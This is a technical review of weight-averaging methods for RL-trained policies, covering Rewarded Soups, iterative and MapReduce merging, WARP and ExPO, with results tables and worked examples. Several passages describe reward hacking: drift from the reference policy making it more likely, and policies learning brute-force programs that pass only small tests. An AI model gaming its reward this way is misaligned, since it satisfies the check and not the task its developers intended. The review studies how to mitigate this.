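To serve people with different priorities, a developer may want many policies, each with a different balance between the same rewards. If the developer trains on a weighted sum of the rewards, each balance needs its own training run. The developer can avoid most of these runs by training one policy for each reward, then averaging the policies' weights in different proportions to get the balances in between.

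### One training run per reward

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced the method a year before the same first author used weight averaging for reward models in WARM. It has three steps:

1. Make N copies of one pretrained language model, and train each copy with reinforcement learning on a different reward. This gives N policies with parameters θ₁, …, θ_N.
2. Choose coefficients λ₁, …, λ_N that are zero or positive and add up to one.
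3. Average each parameter with these coefficients and run the resulting network: θ = λ₁·θ₁ + … + λ_N·θ_N

The coefficients are applied only after training, so the developer can change the balance between rewards without retraining. If a user's priorities are known, the developer can use them directly as the coefficients. Otherwise, the developer tries several sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keeps the best.

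Suppose a developer wants a policy for every weighting of the rewards, in steps of 0.1. Training on each weighted sum takes 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, while Rewarded Soups takes one run per reward. Rewarded Soups saves no runs for a developer who needs only one weighting and knows which, because training on that weighted sum takes a single run.

The method relies on two assumptions. One is linear mode connectivity, which Rame and colleagues extend from accuracy to rewards. For every reward R_k,

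R_k(λ₁·θ₁ + … + λ_N·θ_N) ≥ λ₁·R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N·R_k(θ_N)

The other assumption is that the averaged policies lie on the Pareto front of all policies the same procedure could train from the same starting point.

The Pareto assumption is much stronger than connectivity. A developer could reach the right-hand side of the inequality by keeping all the policies instead of merging them and picking one at random for each prompt, with the coefficients as probabilities. Connectivity therefore guarantees only that merging does no worse than this random choice.

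### Language and image experiments

For the language tests, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using PPO and low-rank adapters. In summarization, one reward model favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. They compared the averaged policies with policies trained on weighted sums of the same two rewards, and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. They made the same comparison for image captions using BLEU1, which measures how many of the generated caption's words also appear in captions written by people, and ROUGE, which measures how much of the human captions the generated caption covers.

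| Task | Rewards | Area, averaged policies | Area, weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, factual accuracy | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, factual accuracy | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The averaged policies were 8% worse on news and about 1% better on Reddit posts, with only two training runs for each front.

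The other language tasks were answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. On these, the front of averaged policies passed through roughly the same point as a single policy trained on the mean of two rewards. These tasks were a less demanding test of averaging, because the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training, so their scores were unlikely to conflict much.

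In captioning, the method also worked for five rewards at once. The equal average of five policies beat the starting network on every measure except CIDEr, which that network had already been trained on. Using a user's weights on the rewards as the averaging coefficients was close to optimal.

To test weight averaging on image generation, Rame and colleagues used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two reward models for aesthetic quality, ava and cafe. They generated 10,000 images. For each reward, they discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned a tenth of the model's parameters on the rest, giving more weight to images with higher scores. The averaged models did better than jointly trained ones. Adding 10 or 20% of the cafe model to the ava model even improved the ava score, perhaps because averaging removed some of the noise from fine-tuning.

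The method did less well on two other tasks. One was locating a described object in a picture, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Equally averaging the networks trained on each reward gave about the same accuracy as before reinforcement learning, so the gains cancelled out. Joint training did no better. The other task was making a simulated humanoid walk, with one reward for speed alone and another that also penalized forceful movements. A policy trained directly on an intermediate penalty slightly outperformed the averaged policies.

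The language tests scored the policies with the same reward models used to train them, so the results show that averaging preserves high scores from those models, but not that people would prefer the answers.

### Why the average can miss the best compromise

A small example shows how an average can satisfy linear mode connectivity and still be a poor compromise. Suppose a policy has only two parameters, x and y, and its rewards are

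helpfulness = −9x² − y²

harmlessness = −(1 − x)² − 9(1 − y)²

Helpfulness depends mostly on x and is highest at x = y = 0. Harmlessness depends mostly on y and is highest at x = y = 1.

| Policy | x | y | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Trained on harmlessness | 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Average of these two | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Trained on the mean of the rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

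The average scores well above the −5 expected from choosing a specialist by coin toss. But joint training does much better than the average, because it can keep x near the value required for helpfulness and y near the value required for harmlessness. A single coefficient λ moves both parameters by the same proportion, so no average of the two specialists can reach that point.

Rame and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss from averaging when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters, as they are here. The averages are optimal if all the rewards have the same curvature. If both rewards in the example had a factor of 9 on x and 1 on y, the halfway point would be the best equal compromise.

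In real networks, the reward also may not change smoothly as the weights move from one specialist to another. As with reward models, averaging can fail once training has moved the networks too far apart. A KL penalty helps keep the policies close, but longer training and strongly conflicting rewards push them apart. A developer who trains each specialist to its highest score may therefore end up with specialists that merge badly.

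### Merging during training

One remedy is to merge the policies before they have drifted far. Iterative Rewarded Soups (Ghari et al.) trains each specialist on its own reward for m steps, averages the specialists' weights, and then continues training all of them from the average.

At m = 1, this is the same as training on a weighted sum if the updates are plain gradient steps. Starting from shared parameters θ, specialist i moves to θ + η·∇Rᵢ, where ∇Rᵢ is the direction that raises its reward fastest and η is the step size. With weights wᵢ that add up to one, the average is

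w₁·(θ + η·∇R₁) + … + w_N·(θ + η·∇R_N) = θ + η·∇(w₁·R₁ + … + w_N·R_N)

which is one step on the weighted sum. If m equals the total number of steps, the policies merge only once, at the end, and the method is ordinary Rewarded Soups.

In the two-parameter example, suppose each round moves a specialist half of the remaining distance to its optimum in the parameter that matters more to its reward, and a tenth of the distance in the other. After many rounds, the merged policy settles at x = 0.17 and y = 0.83, where both rewards are −0.94, close to the −0.9 of joint training. The rounds have to be short, because specialists trained to convergence would return to the same two points each time, and the rewards at their average would stay at −2.5 however often they merged.

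Ghari and colleagues prove a bound on how far the merged policy falls short of the best one for the weighted sum. One term grows with (m − 1)², which rises from 9 at m = 4 to 1,521 at m = 40. The proof assumes that each loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but neural network losses are not.

The experiments used three equally weighted rewards for each task. The language task was summarizing Reddit posts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The other tasks used versions of GPT-2 to generate small molecules with certain energy properties and DNA sequences that are active in particular cells. The table shows average scores.

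| Task | Steps between merges / total | Weighted sum | Rewarded Soups | Iterative Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 4 / 100 | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences | 8 / 200 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summaries | 40 / 160 | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

Merging repeatedly improved on merging once by 7% for molecules, 5% for DNA and 2.5% for summaries. The figures for molecules and DNA cover only outputs on the Pareto front of each method's 10,000 samples, so they describe the best designs rather than typical ones. The results have no margins of error, so the small gain on summaries is hard to interpret. The weighted-sum baseline also used a different implementation from the m = 1 case of the algorithm, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of merging less often than every step.

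A higher average reward did not always mean a better balance. Ghari and colleagues also divided each output's mean reward by the standard deviation of its three rewards, so a higher ratio indicates more even performance. For molecules, the ratio was 3.59 with repeated merging and 4.27 with a single merge. The two methods were practically equal for DNA, and repeated merging was more even for summaries.

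### MapReduce LoRA

*MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for image and video generators. Each round trains a separate low-rank adapter for every reward, averages the adapters and adds the result to the model's weights. The merged model becomes both the starting point and the reference policy for the next round, so the KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved in the current round. Over several rounds, the model can therefore drift further from the original model than the penalty indicates.

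Repeated rounds also address a weakness of averaging that grows with the number of rewards. If θ₀ is the starting point, the equal average of three specialists is

θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀)/3 + (θ₂ − θ₀)/3 + (θ₃ − θ₀)/3

so it contains only a third of what each specialist learned, apart from anything that they learned in common. Further rounds allow each specialist to recover some of the loss.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with three rewards. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. PickScore predicts which images people prefer. The third measures whether the text in a picture is legible and correct. The joint run trained one model on all three sets of prompts and scored each image with the reward for its prompt's set.

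| Model | GenEval | PickScore | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| GenEval specialist | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.654 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.716 |
| Text specialist | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.934 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 |
| Joint run | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.942 |
| MapReduce LoRA, four merges | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.923 |

Rewarded Soups achieved 44% of the specialist's gain on GenEval, 31% on PickScore and 61% on text. Choosing one of the three specialists at random for each picture would have given average scores of 0.79, 22.34 and 0.768, respectively. The single merged model beat random choice only on text and was slightly worse on PickScore, so linear mode connectivity did not quite hold.

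MapReduce LoRA came close to the specialists on GenEval and text and achieved about half the gain on PickScore. The joint run was slightly better on GenEval and text but hardly improved PickScore. On FLUX.1-dev, another image generator, MapReduce LoRA beat joint training on all three rewards, though the margins were small except on PickScore.

The comparison with Rewarded Soups is uneven because the Rewarded Soups figures come from the first merge, and MapReduce LoRA then trained for three more rounds. Those rounds roughly doubled the total number of training steps across the three rewards, from 10,200 to 20,200. In a separate test that kept the total fixed, ten merges beat one by 11.8% on GenEval, 1.6% on PickScore and 10.7% on text, so merging more often helps. Ten merges beat four by at most 1.1%, which suggests that a few are enough.

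The video results need similar caution. On HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, the visual-quality specialist scored 4.37 on its own reward, and the motion-quality specialist scored 1.66 on its own. The merged model scored higher on both, with 4.81 and 1.81. But it had 895 training steps in total, compared with about 200 for each specialist, so a specialist trained for longer might have caught up.

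Merging early also fixes part of the balance between rewards, which leaves users less choice afterwards. On the image model, text scores after the first round ranged from 0.658 for the GenEval specialist to 0.934 for the text specialist. After the third round, they ranged from 0.850 to 0.954. GenEval scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 after the first round and from 0.78 to 0.92 after the third. Although both ranges narrowed, the lowest score on each reward was much higher.

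With five rewards instead of three, all five scores improved, although reaching similar levels on the original three took 1.66 times as many steps.

Repeated merging converges only approximately to the optimum for the average reward, although Chen and colleagues argue that it reaches the optimum. The example with two parameters satisfies their assumptions, yet its merged policy settles at x = 0.17 and y = 0.83 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. Merging stops changing the policy once the specialists' movements cancel. At the joint optimum, the slopes of the two rewards cancel but the movements do not, because a specialist slows down as it approaches its own optimum. Shorter rounds bring the merged policy closer to the joint optimum.

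### Mixing the rewards before merging

*Bone Soups* (2025) trains each model on a combination of the rewards rather than on a single reward, then merges these "backbone models." A fixed rule determines the combinations.

The example with two parameters shows why this can help. One policy is trained with 80% of the weight on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness, and another with the weights reversed. The mostly helpful policy ends up at x = 0.03 and y = 0.69, because raising y improves its harmlessness score and only slightly lowers its helpfulness score. The mostly harmless policy ends up at x = 0.31 and y = 0.97. Averaging the two gives a policy that scores −0.95 on both rewards, compared with −2.5 for the average of pure specialists, with the same number of training runs. The drawback is that averages of these two policies don't include the pure specialists, so a user who cares about only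 one reward gets a policy that scores slightly lower on it.

*Bone Soups* reports a significantly better front than Rewarded Soups in a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with one reward for faithfulness to the post and one for general preference. Its method also beat one that mixes the policies' output probabilities. Its front covered less area than that of Rewards-in-Context, a supervised method that writes the desired scores into the prompt. However, Rewards-in-Context produced only six points on its front and followed the requested balance poorly.

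Chen and colleagues applied MapReduce LoRA to the same summarization task and to an assistant task with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, using Llama-2 7B. After three merges, its front was above those of Rewarded Soups and *Bone Soups* on both tasks. They took the competing curves from the *Bone Soups* paper instead of retraining those policies, so small differences in setup may have affected the comparison. They report that helpfulness rose by 43.4% and harmlessness by 136.7%, but learned reward scores have no natural zero, so these percentages are a poor measure of how much the policies improved.

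### A control task where every average failed

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging on a simulated running robot called a cheetah. Two simulated teachers compared clips of its movements. Teacher A weighted the two parts of the underlying reward 0.6 and 0.4, and teacher B did the reverse. A separate reward model learned each teacher's preferences, and soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in robotics, trained one policy on each. Both policies started from the same network weights.

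| Share of policy B in the average | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 40% | 1,029 | 636 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 60% | 896 | 546 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

The reward fell for both teachers, so this was not a trade-off between them. Their preferences were also fairly similar, so conflict between the rewards is unlikely to explain the collapse. The policy halfway between the two trained policies apparently could not run properly in either teacher's style.

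The published results leave out the two unmerged policies, so the exact loss is uncertain. A measure that gives two thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher and one third to the other allows a rough comparison. By this measure, the halfway policy scores about 605 and the best average about 1,840. LEMUR, which trains a set of policies on different weightings of the learned rewards, reached 4,886 on the same task. That comparison somewhat favors LEMUR, because its score is the best result from the whole set.

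### Language models that survived merging

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with language models. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, once by supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers and once with GRPO. They then merged the models in pairs and measured how much of each skill remained, averaged over all partners.

The table shows scores before merging, after plain averaging, and after TIES, a merging method that drops small parameter changes. Where the models changed a parameter in opposite directions, TIES keeps only the changes in the dominant direction.

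| Task | Supervised: before / averaged / TIES | RL: before / averaged / TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 / 52.0 / 56.8 | 64.6 / 62.1 / 63.3 |
| Programming | 60.5 / 56.0 / 58.0 | 65.6 / 61.7 / 64.3 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 / 49.2 / 47.5 | 90.0 / 84.4 / 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 / 30.8 / 35.8 | 85.2 / 37.8 / 64.6 |
| Ranking documents | 52.8 / 51.6 / 51.3 | 55.7 / 54.4 / 53.1 |
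| Mean | 65.1 / 47.9 / 49.9 | 72.2 / 60.1 / 67.1 |

With TIES, the models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7% of their average score, while the supervised models lost 23%. With plain averaging, which Rewarded Soups uses, the losses were 17% and 26% respectively. (For the supervised models, the paper reports losses of 19% with TIES and 22% with plain averaging, because it lists their mean before merging as 61.5, although the five scores average 65.1.) Most of the 17% loss came from the logic puzzles, where plain averaging more than halved the score. On the other four tasks together, the loss was about 5%.

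The advantage of reinforcement learning with GRPO also appeared with PPO and REINFORCE++, and with other base models of 3 and 24 billion parameters.

Ren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the size of the changes. In mathematics, supervised fine-tuning moved the parameters by a distance of 6.5 and reinforcement learning by only 0.78. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers moved them by 2.36, so learning from the model's own text seems to account for much of the reduction.

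The size of the parameter changes cannot fully explain the drop in performance, however. When the researchers moved a supervised model's parameters by the same distance in a random direction, its performance barely changed. Moving them toward the merged model harmed performance, so the changes for different tasks must have conflicted.

### What separates the two results

The language models were extensively pretrained, while the two cheetah policies probably were not. LEMUR does include a pretraining phase, but its purpose is to collect varied experience for training. Without extensive pretraining, a shared starting point may not be enough for linear mode connectivity, and Adikari and colleagues tentatively explain their result in a similar way. Control tasks themselves do not seem to be the obstacle, because averaging worked almost as well as joint training for the humanoid of Rame and colleagues,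 and their method requires a pretrained starting point.

Soft actor-critic also has no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. It rewards varied actions, but this does not keep the weights near their starting values. And the cheetah has to keep its balance through a long sequence of movements, so a small error in one may spoil all the later ones.

The language experiment was also an easier test of merging than combining helpfulness and harmlessness would be. A model can learn to program without becoming worse at following instructions, and the prompts for the two tasks look different, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness favor different answers to the same prompt. Ren and colleagues did not merge policies trained on conflicting rewards or compare their merged models with joint training. Their result shows that merged models can retain skills, but not that averaging two policies with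 conflicting rewards produces a good compromise.

Their rewards also came from automatic checks, which may have kept the changes unusually small. An answer's advantage determines how strongly it changes the policy, and they prove that, for one prompt, the average size of the advantage is at most the standard deviation of the reward. If a reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this limit falls from 0.5 when half the answers are correct to 0.1 when 99% are, so training slows down once the policy has mastered the task.

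GRPO divides the advantage by that standard deviation, but with such rewards the advantage's average size still falls, from 1 to 0.2 in the same example. A learned reward model, however, rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. If its scores follow a normal distribution, the average size after division is about 0.8, however close together the scores are. A policy trained with a learned reward model can keep changing long after its answers have stopped improving, so specialists trained this way may merge less well than these did.

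## Averaging policies with each other and with their starting point

Averaging weights is also useful when all the policies train on the same reward. The aim is then to gain more reward for a given amount of drift, measured as the KL divergence from the policy before reinforcement learning. Drift makes reward hacking more likely and can also make a policy lose skills.

### The alignment tax

RLHF can make a language model worse at tasks that the reward doesn't measure, such as translation. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured it on OpenLLaMA-3B. They fine-tuned the model on conversations and then trained it to be helpful and harmless. In their main experiments, they replaced PPO with a simpler loop that repeatedly trains the policy on its own best-of-n answers.

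As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined too.

One remedy needs no further training. Let θ₀ be the weights before RLHF and θ the weights after it. The developer runs the network

θ_α = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ

with α between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues compared this with stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only low-rank adapters, and training the policy to imitate the outputs of its starting point. All of these reduced the tax at some cost in reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. They also tried mixing pretraining text into the training data. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, this did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, probably because the text covered only about 0.01% of what the model had originally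 read.

Their explanation uses a simplified model in which each policy relies on n weak features, and each feature fails with some probability. If the policies before and after RLHF rely on entirely different features, and the tasks are similar enough for both sets to be useful, the averaged network is as accurate as one with 2n features. Averaging adds nothing if both policies rely on the same features. It also adds nothing if the tasks are unrelated, because one policy's features don't help with the other's task.

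This suggests that averaging should help most in the lowest layers, which represent basic properties of words used in every task. To test this, Lin and colleagues divided the network's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging only the lowest part improved both the reward and the older skills.

They then gave each part its own α and searched for the combination with the highest reward, keeping the mean of the three values fixed. They call this heterogeneous model averaging. Dividing the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably because the search fitted the reward too closely. The table shows the effect on two versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained with direct preference optimization. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments.

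| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With heterogeneous averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With heterogeneous averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, though some only barely. The table omits the models' scores from before preference training, so it doesn't show how much of the alignment tax was recovered by averaging. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of it remains.

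They recommend α = 0.2 and report that this reduces the tax without hurting performance on the preference task. By their formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made to the weights. So small a share seems unlikely to preserve the whole benefit, so 0.2 may instead be the starting model's share.

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) merges in the starting model during training instead of afterwards. It treats each optimizer step as a small set of changes that can be merged, and modifies the step so that it also preserves the basic skills the model had before RLHF.

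### A moving anchor for the KL penalty

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, average policies at three points in training. The name stands for weight averaged rewarded policies, and the method is the counterpart of WARM, which averages reward models. One round has three stages:

1. Train M policies separately from the same starting weights, with a KL penalty that measures each policy's distance from a moving average of its own weights.
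2. Merge the M policies by spherical interpolation.
3. Average the merged policy with the starting weights, and begin the next round from the result.

In ordinary RLHF, the reference policy, or anchor, stays fixed throughout training. In WARP, the anchor follows the policy. After each training step, its weights become

θ_ema ← (1 − μ)·θ_ema + μ·θ

where θ is the policy's current weights. With μ = 0.01, the starting weights make up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. If the policy moves at a steady pace, the anchor settles 99 steps behind it. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves, while its total distance from the start can keep growing.

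With a fixed anchor, training settles where the pulls of the penalty and the reward balance. A moving anchor catches up with any policy that stops changing, and the penalty then disappears. Training can therefore settle only where the reward model's score has stopped rising. A moving anchor delays overoptimization but does not prevent it, so the developer still has to stop training in time or move the policy back toward its starting point afterwards.

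Ramé and colleagues tested the anchor on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, using a variant of REINFORCE for up to 9,000 steps. Without any penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and they ended the run. With a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at −0.62 for β = 0.1 and at −0.46 for β = 0.01. The moving anchor with β = 0.1 went on to higher rewards. The fixed anchor with β = 0.01 matched it only while the KL divergence was low. (The paper gives μ as 0.01 in its general settings and 0.1 in its description of this experiment.)

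Later work has used moving anchors for language models. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses one in reinforcement learning, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses one in RLHF with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The penalty in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the anchor's probabilities for each token. The penalty is therefore largest when the policy gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the anchor.

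### Merging policies by spherical interpolation

Let δ₁ = θ₁ − θ_init and δ₂ = θ₂ − θ_init be the changes that training made to two policies with the same starting weights θ_init. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, combines them as

θ = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)·Ω) / sin Ω]·δ₁ + [sin(λ·Ω) / sin Ω]·δ₂

where Ω is the angle between the two changes and λ sets the balance. If both changes have length l, the merged change also has length l. A plain average shortens it to

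l · √(1 − 2·(1 − cos Ω)·(λ − λ²))

For an equal merge (λ = 0.5) of changes at a right angle, this is 0.71·l.

In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, the angle between the changes was close to 90°, even though the runs differed only in the order of the prompts. At 90°, an equal SLERP merge gives each change a weight of 0.71, compared with 0.5 in a plain average. The SLERP merge therefore lies in the same direction from the start as the plain average, but 41% further away.

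One possible explanation for its success is that each run's change has a part shared by both runs and a part unique to that run. Averaging keeps the shared part at full length but shortens the unique part to 0.71 of its length, because the two runs' unique parts point in different directions. Moving 41% further then restores the unique part's length and makes the shared part 41% longer than in either policy. If the shared part earns the reward, the merged policy should score higher than both original policies.

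The spherical merge scored a higher reward than the separate policies and their plain average, at a slightly higher KL divergence. Plain averaging mainly lowered the divergence. Ramé and colleagues explain the lower divergence by assuming that the network's predictions change linearly with its weights, so that the averaged policy behaves like a mixture of the two policies. The KL divergence of a mixture from a fixed reference is never more than the average of the two separate divergences.

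SLERP has to be applied to the changes made by fine-tuning rather than to the full weights. Fine-tuning alters the weights so little that the angle between two full sets of weights is almost zero, and at that angle SLERP becomes a plain average. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that SLERP on full weights gave nearly the same results as plain averaging. They also calculated a separate angle for each of the network's 28 layers.

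With more than two policies, Ramé and colleagues merged them one at a time, giving the m-th policy λ = 1/m. This doesn't weight the policies equally. If the changes in three policies are at right angles to one another, their weights are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50. Ramé and colleagues call this generalization suboptimal, but the results varied little across five repetitions. The trade-off between reward and KL divergence improved as they merged more policies, up to five, the most they tried.

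### Pulling the merged policy back

The third stage uses the same interpolation as the remedy for the alignment tax:

θ_η = (1 − η)·θ_init + η·θ_merged

Ramé and colleagues usually set η to 0.3. If two policies' changes are at a right angle to each other, the next round starts with about 21% of each change.

As η fell, the KL divergence fell almost in proportion, while the reward fell less than proportionally. At η = 0.3, the policy therefore kept more than 30% of the gain in reward with at most 30% of the divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a standard approximation in which, for very small changes to the weights, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. Under that approximation, η = 0.3 would leave only 9% of the divergence, so these policies had moved too far for it to hold.

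Beating proportionality is a weak test, because choosing randomly between the merged policy and the starting policy for each prompt would already match it. A stricter test compares the pulled-back policies with earlier checkpoints from the training runs, since a developer can also limit drift by stopping early. The pulled-back policies had higher rewards at the same KL divergence. Longer training improved the results even at low divergence, as long as the developer then chose a smaller η.

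### WARP's results with Gemma

Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds with two policies each and compared the results with Mistral and Mixtral, two open models of the time. In each pair of answers, the preferred one earned 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points depending on how much better it was, and the rejected one lost the same amount. The table shows average scores, so a positive number means the model in that row did better than its opponent.

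| Model | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B, version 2 | Against Mistral 7B, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, first release | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B, release 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Moving anchor only | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, one round | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The third and fourth rows come closest to isolating the effect of the merge. One round of WARP scored 0.05 to 0.07 points higher than a policy trained with the moving anchor alone, but it needed two training runs instead of one. Two more rounds added at most another 0.05 points, and later rounds added nothing.

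Some of the gain may come from the extra training. Three rounds took 46,000 training steps, about five times the usual 9,000 for a single run. The paper doesn't test whether one policy trained for 46,000 steps and then averaged with its starting point would have done as well. The runs within a round are independent, so a developer with enough hardware can do them at the same time.

After three rounds, the model also scored higher than Gemma 7B 1.1 on six standard benchmarks. It scored 66.8 to Gemma's 55.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 57.6 to 56.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of merging, because Gemma 7B 1.1 is a separate release and the benchmark table doesn't include an unmerged policy from the same training.

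Ramé and colleagues trained on the largest reward model they had, so they had no stronger one to check the reward curves against. A higher reward at the same KL divergence could still include more reward hacking. The comparisons with Mistral and Mixtral are better evidence that the answers improved.

### Extrapolating past the trained policy

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, move the weights in the opposite direction. Their method, ExPO, continues past the trained policy:

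θ₂ = θ₁ + α·(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the model before preference training and θ₁ the model after it. With α = 0.5, the new model is half as far again from the start. If Q measures the quality of a model, then for small α

Q(θ₂) ≈ Q(θ₁) + α·∇Q(θ₁)·(θ₁ − θ₀)

so extrapolation helps if quality was still rising in the direction of training when training ended. This is plausible for many models, because a KL penalty deliberately holds the policy back.

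They applied ExPO to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they chose α between 0.1 and 0.5 using a reward model that was not used in its training. Choosing α for a model with 7 billion parameters requires one GPU with 24 GB of memory.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline, all twelve win rates rose, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The benchmark's correction for the advantage of longer answers reduced the average gain to 2.1 points. For the 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, the win rate rose from 36.1% to 46.2%, but the corrected rate rose only from 24.9% to 27.2%.

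The method amplifies whatever preference training changed, including any learned bias towards long answers. In a second experiment that shows how much this can vary, Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on different shares of one preference dataset and then extrapolated from each result.

| Share of the data | Win rate before / after ExPO (%) | Length-corrected rate before / after ExPO (%) |
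|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 / 11.5 | 9.1 / 14.7 |
| 10% | 5.9 / 17.9 | 10.4 / 16.3 |
| 20% | 8.6 / 22.7 | 12.9 / 21.3 |
| 40% | 12.1 / 17.7 | 14.6 / 16.6 |
| 100% | 14.7 / 18.0 | 17.3 / 20.2 |

The extrapolated model trained on 20% of the data beat the extrapolated model trained on all of it. This fits the idea that lightly trained models stop well short of their best point. But after the length correction, the model trained on 40% of the data gained the least, even less than the fully trained one, so the amount of training alone doesn't predict the benefit. The direction of the change also has to be good, which a developer can find out only by testing.

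Extrapolation and WARP's final stage are compatible, although they move the weights in opposite directions. Pulling back toward the starting point suits a policy that has drifted too far, and extrapolating suits one that is still short of its best after training. WARP does some of both, since its spherical merge already lies beyond the plain average. Ramé and colleagues also tried extrapolating from the plain average, which reached some of the same high rewards, but the plain average still did worse than the spherical merge at high KL divergence.

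### Extrapolation in programming

One can also extrapolate along the line between two trained policies. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used this against a simple form of reward hacking in competitive programming. A program that tries every possibility may pass tests with small inputs but run out of time on large ones. A policy trained only on small tests learns to write such programs.

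They trained separate policies from the same starting model with rewards of different strictness. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, and the strictest required it to pass every test. They then evaluated each policy on new problems with the full set of tests. On hard problems, stricter training led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers or crashed, so the share of solved problems hardly changed.

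With θ_loose and θ_strict for the two policies' weights, the combined model is

θ_α = (1 − α)·θ_loose + α·θ_strict

Values of α between 0 and 1 reproduced the trade-off that otherwise required a series of training runs. Values above 1 extended it, so that even fewer programs ran out of time or memory but even more were wrong. For the 32-billion-parameter model with access to a Python tool, the share of solved problems stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to α = 1.5. It fell outside that range, mostly because the model used up its token limit before producing a valid program. The usable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

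The gain was in speed. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues compared the strict policy with the model at α = 2 on 141 problems that both solved. The extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average (95% interval 1.04 to 1.27), and 1.30 times as fast on problems where the strict policy's program took more than a second. A language model compared the programs and classified 48% of the improvements as better algorithms or data structures and 33% as smaller savings, such as faster reading of input.

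This comparison leaves out the problems that the model failed because of extrapolation. It also uses a value of α beyond the range in which the share of solved problems stayed flat, so a developer would have to weigh the faster programs against the lost solutions. The set of solved problems changes considerably with α. The models solved 24% of the hard problems at every value of α, 47% at only some values, and 28% at none.

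The same idea might work against other kinds of reward hacking. A developer would train one policy with a reward that encourages the unwanted behaviour and another with a reward that discourages it, then extrapolate away from the first. The two runs should differ in as little else as possible. This is easier when one reward simply leaves out some tests than when the rewards come from learned models, whose scores usually differ in many ways at once. Even in this controlled experiment, moving between the two policies changed correctness as well as efficiency. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues also combined a policy that was better on its first attempt with one that was better over many attempts. Interpolation between them worked smoothly, but extrapolation added little.

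### Merged experts in a corporate model

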